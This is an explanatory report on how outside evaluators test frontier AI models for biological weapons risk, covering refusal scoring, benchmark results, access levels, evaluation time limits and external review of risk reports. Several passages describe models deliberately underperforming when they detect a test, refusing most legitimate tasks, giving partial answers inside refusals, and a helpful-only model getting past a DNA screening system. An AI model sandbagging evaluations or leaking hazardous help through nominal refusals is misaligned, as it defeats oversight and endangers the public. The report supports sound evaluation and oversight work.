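Counting refusals as failures assumes that the model could answer none of the questions it refused, and refusal correction assumes that it would answer them as accurately as the rest. The correction is reasonable if the refused questions are about as hard as the others, but a model is more likely to refuse hazardous questions, which may also be more specialised. This model's true score would be 52.5% if it could answer 30% of the questions it refused, and 70% if it could answer 80% of them.

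OpenAI's upper bound counts refusals as successes, which sets *q* at one and gives 77% in this example. OpenAI calls the result "refusal-adjusted", which is easy to confuse with SecureBio's "refusal-corrected". In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the choice of method determines whether Astra beats the 80% expert baseline on a 60-question test of hands-on know-how. Astra scored 63.33% with refusals counted as failures and 90% with refusals counted as successes. Those figures imply that it refused or sidestepped 16 questions and got 38 of the other 44 right, for a refusal-corrected score of about 86%.

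How refusals are scored can also change the ranking of models. On World-Class Bio, GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions and scored 57.2% on the rest, which puts it ahead of the GPT-5.5 checkpoint. If refusals had counted as failures, it would have scored about 48% and fallen behind. The problem is worse for Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4. It had a higher refusal-corrected score than GPT-5.5 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but it refused over 90% of the questions, so its score covers less than a tenth of the test.

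All three methods also depend on the evaluator being able to tell a refusal from an answer. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then supplied useful content. It fully or partly refused in 23% of its attempts at the DNA screening task in ABC-Bench, but typically still submitted a partly correct answer. In ABLE, the model often said it could not help, offered a safer alternative, and went on to do work that met some of the original task's requirements. On one ABLE task, the model refused in every run but still earned points.

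Refusal correction removes all of those runs along with their points, which discards evidence of what the model can do. Treating each refusal as a success for the safeguards is the opposite mistake. A developer who counted only how often GPT-5.5 declined would overestimate how much information it was withholding, so evaluators have to read what follows each refusal before they score it.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

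Testing a helpful-only model avoids most of this uncertainty. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio reported results only from checkpoints that still refused, although OpenAI gave a version with reduced refusals to CAISI, the US government's testing centre. For the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio had both a helpful-only version and the version OpenAI expected to launch. OpenAI released the model to a limited group of organisations in June 2026, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes the test results.

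The launch version refused a DNA screening task outright, so SecureBio could not have told from that version alone whether the model lacked the ability or only declined to use it. The helpful-only version set a new record on the task, and on most attempts it found a way past one commercial screening system. The method was already known, and SecureBio judged that it would be inconvenient for an attacker to carry out. The model's ability was therefore considerable, though this result is some way from a practical threat.

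GPT-5.6 Sol set records on three of the four knowledge benchmarks. It scored 68% on World-Class Bio, which SecureBio described as about nine points above GPT-5.5. That comparison uses a GPT-5.5 score that OpenAI gives as 59.7%, but SecureBio's earlier report gave the later GPT-5.5 checkpoint only 53.2%, about 15 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher GPT-5.5 score might come from the released version or from different test settings. Either way, comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's score with the one in the earlier report would overstate the improvement by more than half.

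The gain on the Virology Capabilities Test was small, from 52.0% to about 54%. SecureBio also introduced ReproBAIT, a set of agentic tasks in which a model reads a scientific paper about a biological AI tool and tries to rebuild the tool. GPT-5.6 Sol's versions recovered an average of 82% of the original tools' performance.

SecureBio's biologists used the helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol and concluded that it provided "meaningful expert uplift on dual-use tasks", though people still had to make up for its poor judgement. This is an expert opinion based on using the model. SecureBio did not run an uplift trial, so the assessment does not measure how large the effect is.

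After the limited release, SecureBio used BioTIER to test the safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, which experts thought it should refuse, and answered 99% of the safe ones. According to SecureBio, the best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report both a measure of protection on a shared benchmark and the rate at which their safeguards block harmless prompts. The second measure is needed to identify a model that refuses every dangerous request only because it refuses everything.

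It is still hard to judge risk from the 66%. A response that SecureBio counted as a failure to refuse might contain little that an attacker could use, while some refusals, as with GPT-5.5, might contain a lot of useful information. The test also uses a fixed list of prompts, but a determined person can keep trying to get an answer.

SecureBio's results on GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's system card, and SecureBio does not seem to have published a separate report. It tested a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only checkpoint and two versions with safeguards. Astra scored 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the highest SecureBio had seen. It scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on human pathogens (65.9% against 66.5%) and lower on World-Class Bio (61.6% against 67.6%). A newer and more capable model evidently doesn't always improve on every test, although refusals may have affected the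 comparison. The scores were corrected for refusals, but they came from the version that still refused, even though SecureBio had a helpful-only version. On some of its own tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused notably more than earlier models.

Astra made clearer progress on agentic tasks. Its helpful-only version recovered 83% of the original tools' performance on ReproBAIT, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks. SecureBio had earlier reported 82% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that figure is evidently not comparable. Both Astra checkpoints also completed part of a protein design task that no model had managed before within the time and computing limits. On DNA screening, the helpful-only version averaged 0.728, barely above its predecessor's 0.726. It produced the first response to earn full credit on both of SecureBio's criteria, but the experts who reviewed the response were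 unsure it would work in practice.

SecureBio's assessment of Astra also roughly confirms one of OpenAI's results. OpenAI ran 322 SecureBio virology questions and reported a score of 55.78% counting refusals as failures and 63.11% counting them as successes. Those figures imply a refusal-corrected score of about 60%, roughly two points above SecureBio's. Different versions or settings could easily produce a gap of that size, so the two results broadly agree. This agreement supports the score, but it can't show whether the questions measure danger well, because both teams used the same ones.

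### Two accounts of the same assessment

Most people who read about an outside assessment will probably do so in the developer's system card. For GPT-5.5, they can compare the developer's account with the evaluator's.

| Subject | SecureBio's report | OpenAI's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tests | A score for each test, with comparisons to other models and experts | No scores, but the same conclusion that the model was among the best and beat the experts |
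| Agentic tasks | Results by task, refusal rates and typical errors | A short version of the same findings, noting the high refusal rate on ABLE |
| Quality of refusals | "Relatively robust", but sometimes weakened by rewording and sometimes containing useful content | "Relatively robust", with neither qualification |
| Comparison with GPT-5.4 | Behaviour "consistent with" the earlier model | "Stronger guardrails" than the earlier model |
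| Attempts to break safeguards | Not systematic, so their strength is uncertain | The same caveat |
| Overall concern | Help for experts with sophisticated planning | The same concern, in almost the same words |

OpenAI kept SecureBio's most worrying conclusion and its warning about untested safeguards, which are the first things a company would have cut if it were trying to hide bad news. Leaving out some scores is also reasonable, because a system card has to summarise many tests. The omission about refusals is harder to excuse. OpenAI reported that the model consistently recognised high-risk prompts and refused to give in-depth practical help, but did not mention that some refusals contained part of the answer.

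The claim of stronger guardrails also goes further than SecureBio's published evidence. SecureBio found the checkpoints cautious, but it described them as similar to GPT-5.4 and could not draw a clear conclusion from BioTIER. OpenAI may have relied on findings that SecureBio shared privately. People outside the two organisations could spot the difference between the claim and the published evidence only because SecureBio released its own report.

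The two accounts of GPT-5.6 Sol differ in a similar way. OpenAI included benchmark scores this time, from whichever version of the model did best, and reported SecureBio's view that the model could provide "substantial uplift" to some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. But OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's work leaves out the BioTIER test, in which the model failed to refuse a third of the high-risk prompts. SecureBio ran that test after the limited release, so the system card may have come too early to include it.

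When SecureBio considers disclosure appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so that its findings aren't taken out of context. Developers see the report in advance and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable results.

### Testers for other developers

Anthropic has used some of the same specialists. According to *SecureBio*, an entry in an unofficial set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, SecureBio helped develop three of the automated tests in Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risk. These were a virology test with images, a DNA screening test, and a set of long virology tasks that SecureBio developed with the consultancy Deloitte and Signature Science, a scientific contractor. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, this is help with expertise.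 It makes Anthropic's tests more credible but doesn't establish that anyone outside the company checked the results or Anthropic's conclusions.

Because OpenAI also relies on SecureBio, the two companies' models are easier to compare, but their evaluations may miss the same risks. SecureBio has also tested Google's models, and reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to outscore every expert on the Virology Capabilities Test. An evaluator can also test a model after its public release, so a score in SecureBio's charts doesn't show that the developer asked for a test before release.

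xAI, which makes Grok, names a different tester. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that LatchBio published an independent analysis of Grok 4.6 in September. xAI doesn't specify whether LatchBio had access before release, so this may not have been a pre-release assessment at all. According to xAI, LatchBio publishes its full methods and a score for each model, which lets readers compare Grok with its rivals without relying on xAI's summary.

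LatchBio used two benchmarks that measure different things from SecureBio's main tests. The first mixes routine biological work with 46 tasks that hide a hazard, often in the attached data, so that a model can't succeed just by reacting to alarming words. Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, and it was the only model to exceed 50% on both. The second benchmark covers the genetic monitoring of disease outbreaks. Grok succeeded 53.5% of the time, behind Claude Opus 5 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

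Grok's 59.2% is not directly comparable to GPT-5.6 Sol's 66% on BioTIER, because LatchBio disguised the hazards in its benchmark. Neither benchmark measures whether Grok could help someone make a weapon if its safeguards failed, so a developer could publish excellent refusal results without answering that question. SecureBio's knowledge tests and helpful-only assessments try to answer it.

xAI also wrote that it considers the risk of refusing legitimate biological work "equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use". That is hard to reconcile with the earlier argument for erring on the side of precaution. LatchBio's headline score for refusals combines the two rates in a harmonic mean, an average that falls sharply if either one is low. That is a sensible way to reward a model that can tell the two kinds of task apart, but it gives no extra weight to the hazardous tasks that the model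 carried out.

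## How much access and time does an outside evaluator need?

Refusals limited what SecureBio could learn about GPT-5.5. An outside evaluator can learn only as much as the developer's terms allow. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, counts the evaluator's access as part of the evaluation procedure. Scores from a week with a model that refuses and a month with one that doesn't therefore come from different evaluations, even if the questions were identical.

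In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into three parts: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They drew on published evaluation reports, existing standards, research papers and discussions with experts, and they acknowledge that companies may have private arrangements that differ from the public record.

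### What the evaluator can see and change

With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the model's responses. This access can still be broad, because the developer may supply a helpful-only model, checkpoints from different stages of training, or a version with its content filters switched off. It may also share the raw chain of thought, the reasoning text a model generates before its answer. A biologist could use that text to tell whether a model is unable to answer a question or is withholding the answer. Black-box results depend heavily on the evaluator's skill, because nobody can try every possible prompt.

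Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings. A language model writes in tokens, or short pieces of text, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A grey-box evaluator can read those probabilities and see how the safety filters responded to each prompt and answer. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. This could reveal biological knowledge that ordinary prompting missed. Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning especially valuable when customers will be able to fine-tune the model too.

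White-box access lets evaluators examine the whole system, including its activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Researchers can search these for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, warned that models can increasingly distinguish a test from real use and adapt their behaviour, which undermines safety assessments. If a model recognised a virology test and deliberately underperformed, evaluators who saw only its answers might never detect it.

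The developer can also share information about its training data, the setup in which customers will use the model, its internal test results and its safeguards. A biologist could use a list of the hazardous topics that remained in the training data to decide where to look first. For internal results, the minimum might be a yes-or-no statement, such as OpenAI's assurance to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings on GPT-5 did not contradict OpenAI's own. With full transcripts of the internal tests, an evaluator could check the grading instead of relying on such an assurance.

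### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine these options into three levels. Each level in the table includes everything in the one above it, and the last column gives its likely use in a biological evaluation.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What a biological evaluator could find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including a helpful-only version, raw chain of thought, and filters on or off | Hazardous topics in the training data, instructions given to the model, brief statements about internal results, design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Whether the model has dangerous knowledge that prompting can bring out, and whether the safeguards have obvious gaps |
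| AL2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning, token probabilities and filter responses | Deployment settings and tools, detailed methods behind the internal results | At least 20 business days | Whether further training brings out more ability, how likely some rare answers are, and which safeguard failed |
| AL3 | White-box, including activations and direct tests of the filters | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, the thresholds at which filters act | More than 20 business days | Whether the model may be hiding ability, and whether the developer's own scores hold up |

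Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for a minor update or a low-risk model, AL2 for a significant jump in capability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the results. Under that rule, a new flagship model that might cross its developer's upper biological threshold would call for AL3. In practice, evaluators could not yet get that access, because as of January 2026 none from outside had piloted white-box access on a closed model (one whose developer keeps the underlying files private). Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach". Companies have already offered parts of it, such as fine-tuning and token probabilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic have shared details of their safeguards with the US and UK government testers.

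The paper also matches the levels to the different standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for AI developers, though it acknowledges that the code is open to interpretation.

### The AEF-1 standard

An evaluator also needs to know which offers are too poor to accept. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for organisations that test AI, published AEF-1, a standard that sets "minimum operating conditions" for independent third-party evaluations. Its 26 authors include Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce, who chairs the forum, and Jasper Götting of SecureBio. Five of the eight people who wrote STREAM, the reporting standard for model reports, also worked on AEF-1, as did one of Charnock's co-authors. These documents support one another, but a small, overlapping group of people wrote them.

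AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", so the access an evaluator needs depends on the claim they want to make. Evaluators need the launch version to test refusals and a helpful-only version to test underlying ability. According to Charnock and colleagues, the standard also recommends that evaluators receive relevant information about training, internal results and known vulnerabilities, and that they be able to fine-tune any model that customers can fine-tune.

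SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1 and has adopted it, sorts its own practices under five of the standard's concerns: access and resources, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparent methods, and sensitive information. It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions, and it accepts no funding that depends on the results. Under SecureBio's version of the rules, a public report discloses:

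- which model versions and settings it tested, and when it had access to them
- which tests, software and tools it used, and the results
- who funded the work, if anyone, and any other potential conflicts of interest
- whether its access was too limited to assess something properly, and how that probably affected its judgement of the risk
- whether any redactions materially affect the conclusions

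Several evaluation organisations have adopted the standard voluntarily, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. That puts the obligation on the weaker party, since the developer decides how much access to give. An evaluator offered too little access can refuse, do a smaller assessment, or go ahead and report the shortfall. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this.

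### How long evaluators get

SecureBio went ahead with a short evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, according to its disclosure, which NPR quoted. OpenAI had agreed to five business days of testing before the release. SecureBio got four, spread over six calendar days, and reduced the scope of its assessment. SecureBio also noted that, under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. NPR does not specify what SecureBio cut, so its readers can't tell which risks received less attention.

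Outside evaluators often get little time with a model. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, which included six weekdays. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4, and that Apollo Research and UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

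These figures cast doubt on Charnock and colleagues' description of AL1 as current best practice. AL1 calls for at least 20 business days, and all four windows were less than a third of that. On time alone, SecureBio's assessments of GPT-5.5 and Astra both fall below the taxonomy's lowest level. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given an outside evaluator more than 20 days.

With three weeks or less, evaluators mostly have to rely on tools they already have. They usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. This is a particular problem in biology, because a new test needs specialists to write and check the questions, and then a human baseline. Checking a model's protocol in a laboratory could take longer still. SecureBio did a lot in six weekdays because it had already built its tests. But once GPT-5.5 began refusing most of the protein design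 tasks, SecureBio had little time to obtain a different version from OpenAI and start again.

Extra days help only if the evaluator's staff have time to use them. Charnock and colleagues assume that staffing stays the same, so a longer window means more expert hours. SecureBio's three biologists spent about 22 hours in total talking to GPT-5.5, or a little over seven hours each, which would fit into one working day. Four more weeks would have added little to that part of the assessment unless the biologists could also have spent more time on it.

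A longer window also has a drawback. Developers keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so an evaluator who starts four weeks early may test something quite different from the final product. To reduce this problem, the evaluator can use an early checkpoint to build and debug the tests, then repeat the most important ones on the version the developer expects to launch.

### Why rare answers are hard to find

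A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and a detailed answer on the next. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, points out in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that running a test once is not enough to verify a system.

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer with probability *p* on each try. The chance that *n* tries in a row are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer is:

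1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an answer appears in 1% of tries, an evaluator has about a 63% chance of seeing it at least once in 100 tries and about a 95% chance in 300. In general, a 95% chance takes roughly 3/*p* tries, where *p* is the probability that the answer appears on any one try and is small. That means about 3,000 tries for an answer that appears once in a thousand, and 30,000 for one that appears once in ten thousand.

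SecureBio ran each of its knowledge tests on GPT-5.5 at least ten times. That is enough for a stable average score but far too few to rule out a rare dangerous answer to any particular question. Even a model that answered a question dangerously a quarter of the time would give ten harmless answers in a row about 6% of the time.

Someone also has to read the responses. Reading 300 responses to a single request would take 25 hours at five minutes each, which is more time than SecureBio's biologists spent on all their conversations with GPT-5.5. Software can grade responses much faster, but it may miss useful content in a response that looks like a refusal.

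Rare answers matter because a popular model has far more users than testers. An answer that appears once in 10,000 tries has only about a 3% chance of turning up in 300 tests, but it would appear about 100 times in a million such requests. How much this would help an attacker depends partly on the other 9,999 answers. Anyone would notice a single answer among refusals, but only someone with training could pick out the correct answer among plausible wrong ones.

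The formula assumes that *p* is the same on every try and that the result of one try doesn't affect the next. Repeating one prompt in fresh conversations, with the same model version and settings, nearly meets these conditions. Changing the prompt breaks them. Suppose one phrasing in a hundred always produces the dangerous answer and the rest never do. The average is still 1%, but an evaluator who picks one phrasing at random and repeats it 300 times has only a 1% chance of finding the answer, while one who picks a phrasing at random for each of the 300 tries has a 95% chance. A real attacker may do better than either by learning from each refusal and adjusting the next request.

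Grey-box access can save some of this work. With token probabilities, an evaluator can calculate how likely an answer is by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, without sampling until the answer appears. This is most useful for short answers, such as a letter in a multiple-choice test. It is less useful for long explanations, which the model could word in many ways, and for models that reason at length before answering, because the answer then depends on reasoning that varies between tries.

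### What wider access would cost

Developers have reasons to limit access, including protecting trade secrets. An evaluator that can see token probabilities may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design. An evaluator that works for several companies, as SecureBio does, could also accidentally pass knowledge from one to another.

The main proposed remedy is a controlled interface that lets the evaluator run approved kinds of tests while the model stays on the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues propose adding confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically, and logs of everything the evaluator does. Developers already offer black-box testing this way, but a white-box version for closed models is untested.

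A controlled interface protects the developer's secrets better than the evaluator's. The developer could in principle collect the questions that pass through its servers and train its next model on them. SecureBio forbids this in its contracts. It also withholds the answers to its private tests, reports only summary scores so that developers can't tune a model on particular tasks, and adds "canary strings", unique markers that help reveal whether a test has leaked. A secure enclave, a sealed computing environment, could protect both sides' data. But the enclaves that Charnock and colleagues describe still require everyone involved to be online at the same time, and the researchers think such privacy tools need to become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

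The second drawback is the risk of misuse, which is more serious in biology than in most fields. A dishonest evaluator could misuse a helpful-only model, and a thief who broke into the evaluator's systems might gain the same access. *Securing External Deeper-than-Black-Box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) recommends several layers of defence against both insiders and cyberattacks. This could mean vetting staff, giving each person only the access their job requires, and doing the most sensitive work on the developer's premises. When OpenAI tightened security around Astra before its release, it said it would provide recommended security controls to outside partners running higher-risk tests, according to SecurityBrief Asia.

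Charnock and colleagues expect measures like these to work for AI mainly because banks, drug manufacturers and other regulated industries use them routinely. But AI evaluation carries a risk that bank inspection doesn't, because a corrupt evaluator could misuse the model itself, not just leak a client's records. AI companies also have little experience of outsiders working on site. Anthropic announced what NPR calls the field's first embedded evaluation partnership only in September 2026, giving staff from the consulting firm Accenture access similar to an employee's. It is too early to know how well this arrangement protects the company or how much it helps the evaluators.

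Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) wrote *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank. They consulted 39 experts, partly through three workshops in late 2025. Their work shows that specialists are taking the problem seriously, but it rests mainly on consultation, which cannot replace a trial of the proposed controls. Google, which would have to grant such access to its own models, supported the project.

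Outside testing also takes up the time of the developer's staff, who have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise sensitive work, often in the busiest weeks before a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest two measures that are not technically difficult: appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation, and using standard terms, such as those in AEF-1, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate from scratch.

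Delay is harder to deal with, because 20 business days is four weeks and a competitor may release a model in that time. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company in a hurry could partly make up for a short window with better access or information. Token probabilities, for example, can give a precise result from fewer samples. But they also note that evaluators need more time to use deeper access, so deeper access can't simply replace time. Starting earlier would help more, but evaluators would be testing a less finished model.

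### Testing without an invitation

An invited evaluator works under an agreement with the developer, but a researcher who tests a released model without asking has only the product's terms of use, which commonly forbid attempts to bypass its safeguards. The company could close the researcher's account or threaten to sue, even if the researcher only wanted to report a weakness. Experts at a joint Stanford, MIT and Princeton workshop stressed that outside evaluators need legal protection, according to CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy.

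The usual proposal is a safe harbour, in which a company promises not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow published rules. Many software companies already make a similar promise to people who find security flaws and report them privately.

The rules are harder to write for biology. A researcher who checks whether a model will explain something dangerous may send the same messages as someone who wants to use the answer. If a company tolerated these messages from anyone who claimed good intentions, it would weaken the monitoring that allowed Anthropic to block scientists it suspected of weapons work. Researchers could instead register in advance, agree on limits and report their findings in confidence. But registration favours people at well-known institutions, and an independent researcher without a legal department probably needs the protection more.

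A company also can't promise that a test is legal. Its safe harbour would not bind a prosecutor, and laws such as export controls would still apply. SecureBio takes legal advice on such laws even for assessments developers have invited.

Legal protection would not give an uninvited researcher deeper access either. They would still test the finished product, with its safeguards on and a limit on how many messages each account can send. Charnock and colleagues warn that such limits can leave an evaluator with too few responses for a statistically significant result. The researcher might still prove that a safeguard fails, but would learn very little about the model's underlying ability from a run of refusals.

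## Can outsiders review the whole risk argument?

An evaluator with good access and plenty of time may still check only one part of a developer's case for releasing a model. SecureBio could measure how well GPT-5.5 answered virology questions without knowing how OpenAI weighed that score against its other evidence, or whether anyone at the company objected. To judge the whole case, an outsider has to read the company's evidence and reasoning and decide whether the evidence supports the conclusion, which may not require using the model.

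Outsiders can review a developer's risk argument at different points. Before a release, they can review the developer's evaluation method while there is still time to change it. Once the developer has finished its risk report, outsiders can review the report together with the private material behind it. They can also audit whether the developer followed its own safety framework.

### Reviewing the method: OpenAI's gpt-oss

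In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Anyone can download an open-weight model and alter it, and the developer can't take it back or add safeguards later. OpenAI therefore had to judge before the release how dangerous a capable attacker could make the models.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss. The company's researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology, using tasks related to creating a biological threat and giving it web browsing. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its High threshold. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

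OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review this method. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers received an early draft of the paper and non-public details of the training data and tests, and questioned the paper's authors in a one-hour session. They made 22 recommendations and labelled 12 of them highly urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of those 12.

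Several of the changes affected the biological evidence. OpenAI added training data on troubleshooting laboratory protocols, updated an old version of SecureBio's virology test, and reported refusals separately from other failures. It also added a troubleshooting test that the model could not have seen in training. This appears to be the test with 52 unpublished protocols that OpenAI still used for GPT-5.5 in 2026, so a review of one release seems to have improved the evaluation of later ones.

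OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations and published its reasons:

- The reviewers wanted every evaluation to let the model try several times and keep its best answer. OpenAI had done this in some tests and expected little more from repeating all of them.
- They wanted OpenAI to stop counting ProtocolQA, a test about published laboratory protocols, towards its threshold, because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that removing it would leave a major gap, and that broader changes to its criteria were beyond the scope of the release.
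- They wanted to know how far an open model could fill the gaps that closed models leave when they refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models already answered its harmless stand-in tasks, with one exception, so the comparison would reveal little about real malicious tasks.

The disagreement over ProtocolQA could have affected the outcome. The altered model beat the average human score on virology and the 80th-percentile expert on hands-on know-how, but it fell short of the experts on ProtocolQA. Keeping the test therefore preserved a result that supported OpenAI's conclusion. The model also fell short on the new test of unpublished protocols that OpenAI added on the reviewers' advice, so the conclusion didn't depend on ProtocolQA alone.

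OpenAI did not list the eight less urgent recommendations that it left aside, or say whether the reviewers accepted its reasons for declining the other three. The reviewers advised on the method, but OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High, so naming the reviewers does not imply that they endorsed the release.

OpenAI also had to decide whether the release would make the most dangerous open models noticeably more capable. SecureBio tested the altered model and found that it generally outperformed DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open model available when testing began. After two newer open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out, OpenAI ran its own comparison and concluded that they had largely caught up with gpt-oss. The reassuring evidence therefore came from OpenAI rather than from the outside tester. OpenAI's comparison was probably not biased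 toward that conclusion, since in at least one test the company gave its altered model web browsing and tested the rivals without browsing or extra training.

### Reviewing a finished risk report

Anthropic has a more formal process for outside review. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report explaining why it believes the risks of its models are acceptable. Unlike a model report, which accompanies each launch, a Risk Report covers all the company's released models and some internal ones. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on the company's self-reporting.

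Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out what an external reviewer would do. The reviewer receives a version of the report from which Anthropic has removed only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They assess whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, identify any key claims they disagree with, and recommend ways to reduce the risk. They also judge whether Anthropic has removed too much from the public version. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review.

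This could resolve problems that ordinary readers can't. For example, Ho and Berg at Epoch AI couldn't interpret one of Anthropic's planning trials because the scoring range was missing.

Anthropic has to commission such a review only when the Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't meaningfully assess the conclusions. The policy defines "highly capable" by the ability to automate AI research, so crossing CB-2, Anthropic's upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons, would not by itself trigger a review. This is a strange gap, given how much biological evidence has to stay private.

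In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request an external review and approve the choice of reviewers. The trust did not use this power for the August 2026 Risk Report, as the blogger thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He wrote that he would at minimum request a review next time.

Most of the published reviews concern other risks. METR first reviewed a pilot report on sabotage, the danger that a model's own actions could contribute to a later catastrophe. For that review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public would not. METR then reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It found the evidence generally clear but thought more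 analysis would help in places.

METR (2026) was much more critical of a section in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low, relying partly on a survey about how people used the model inside the company. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and poor framing. METR's earlier research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

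METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own tests, and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field, also suggested this.

A biology reviewer could similarly believe that a model falls short of CB-2 but object that the developer consulted too few experts to show it. The objection would matter even if the conclusion were correct, because the developer would probably use the same method on its next, more capable model.

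METR's review did not cover biology, although the same Anthropic Risk Report had sections on chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio has since published an assessment of a recent Anthropic Risk Report, so this kind of review has begun to extend to biology, but it is not yet routine. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, it disclosed outside assessments for some other risks but none for chemical and biological weapons.

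### Auditing the company

A risk report can be well argued and still describe safeguards that aren't working. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed that bioweapon filters had been off for contractor chats, a lapse that The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts at eleven months. An auditor might have discovered this by comparing the company's promises with its system records, but nobody could have discovered it by testing the model's knowledge of biology or by reading an argument that assumed the filters were on.

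Anthropic has promised to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The review covers whether the company followed the main procedures in its policy, and explicitly excludes whether the results were good. A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic published its Risk Reports on time and that the right people approved them, even if the biological reasoning was poor. The policy doesn't promise that the public will see the findings.

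*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much broader kind of audit. Auditors would use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify a company's safety claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. They might examine the model's internals, training process and computing records, read the minutes of safety decisions and interview staff. Some of the paper's 48 authors are at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work if companies adopted the proposal.

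Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | What the auditor can do | What still depends on trusting the company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess the properties of a particular system, as the best current outside assessments do | Much of the information behind the assessment | Recommended starting point for frontier AI |
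| AAL-2 | See more private information and examine risks across the company | Some of the company's statements, but fewer than at AAL-1 | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take less for granted and examine a wider range of systems and processes | That the company has not carried out a serious, well-hidden deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out deception serious enough to affect the findings | Very little | Not yet feasible |

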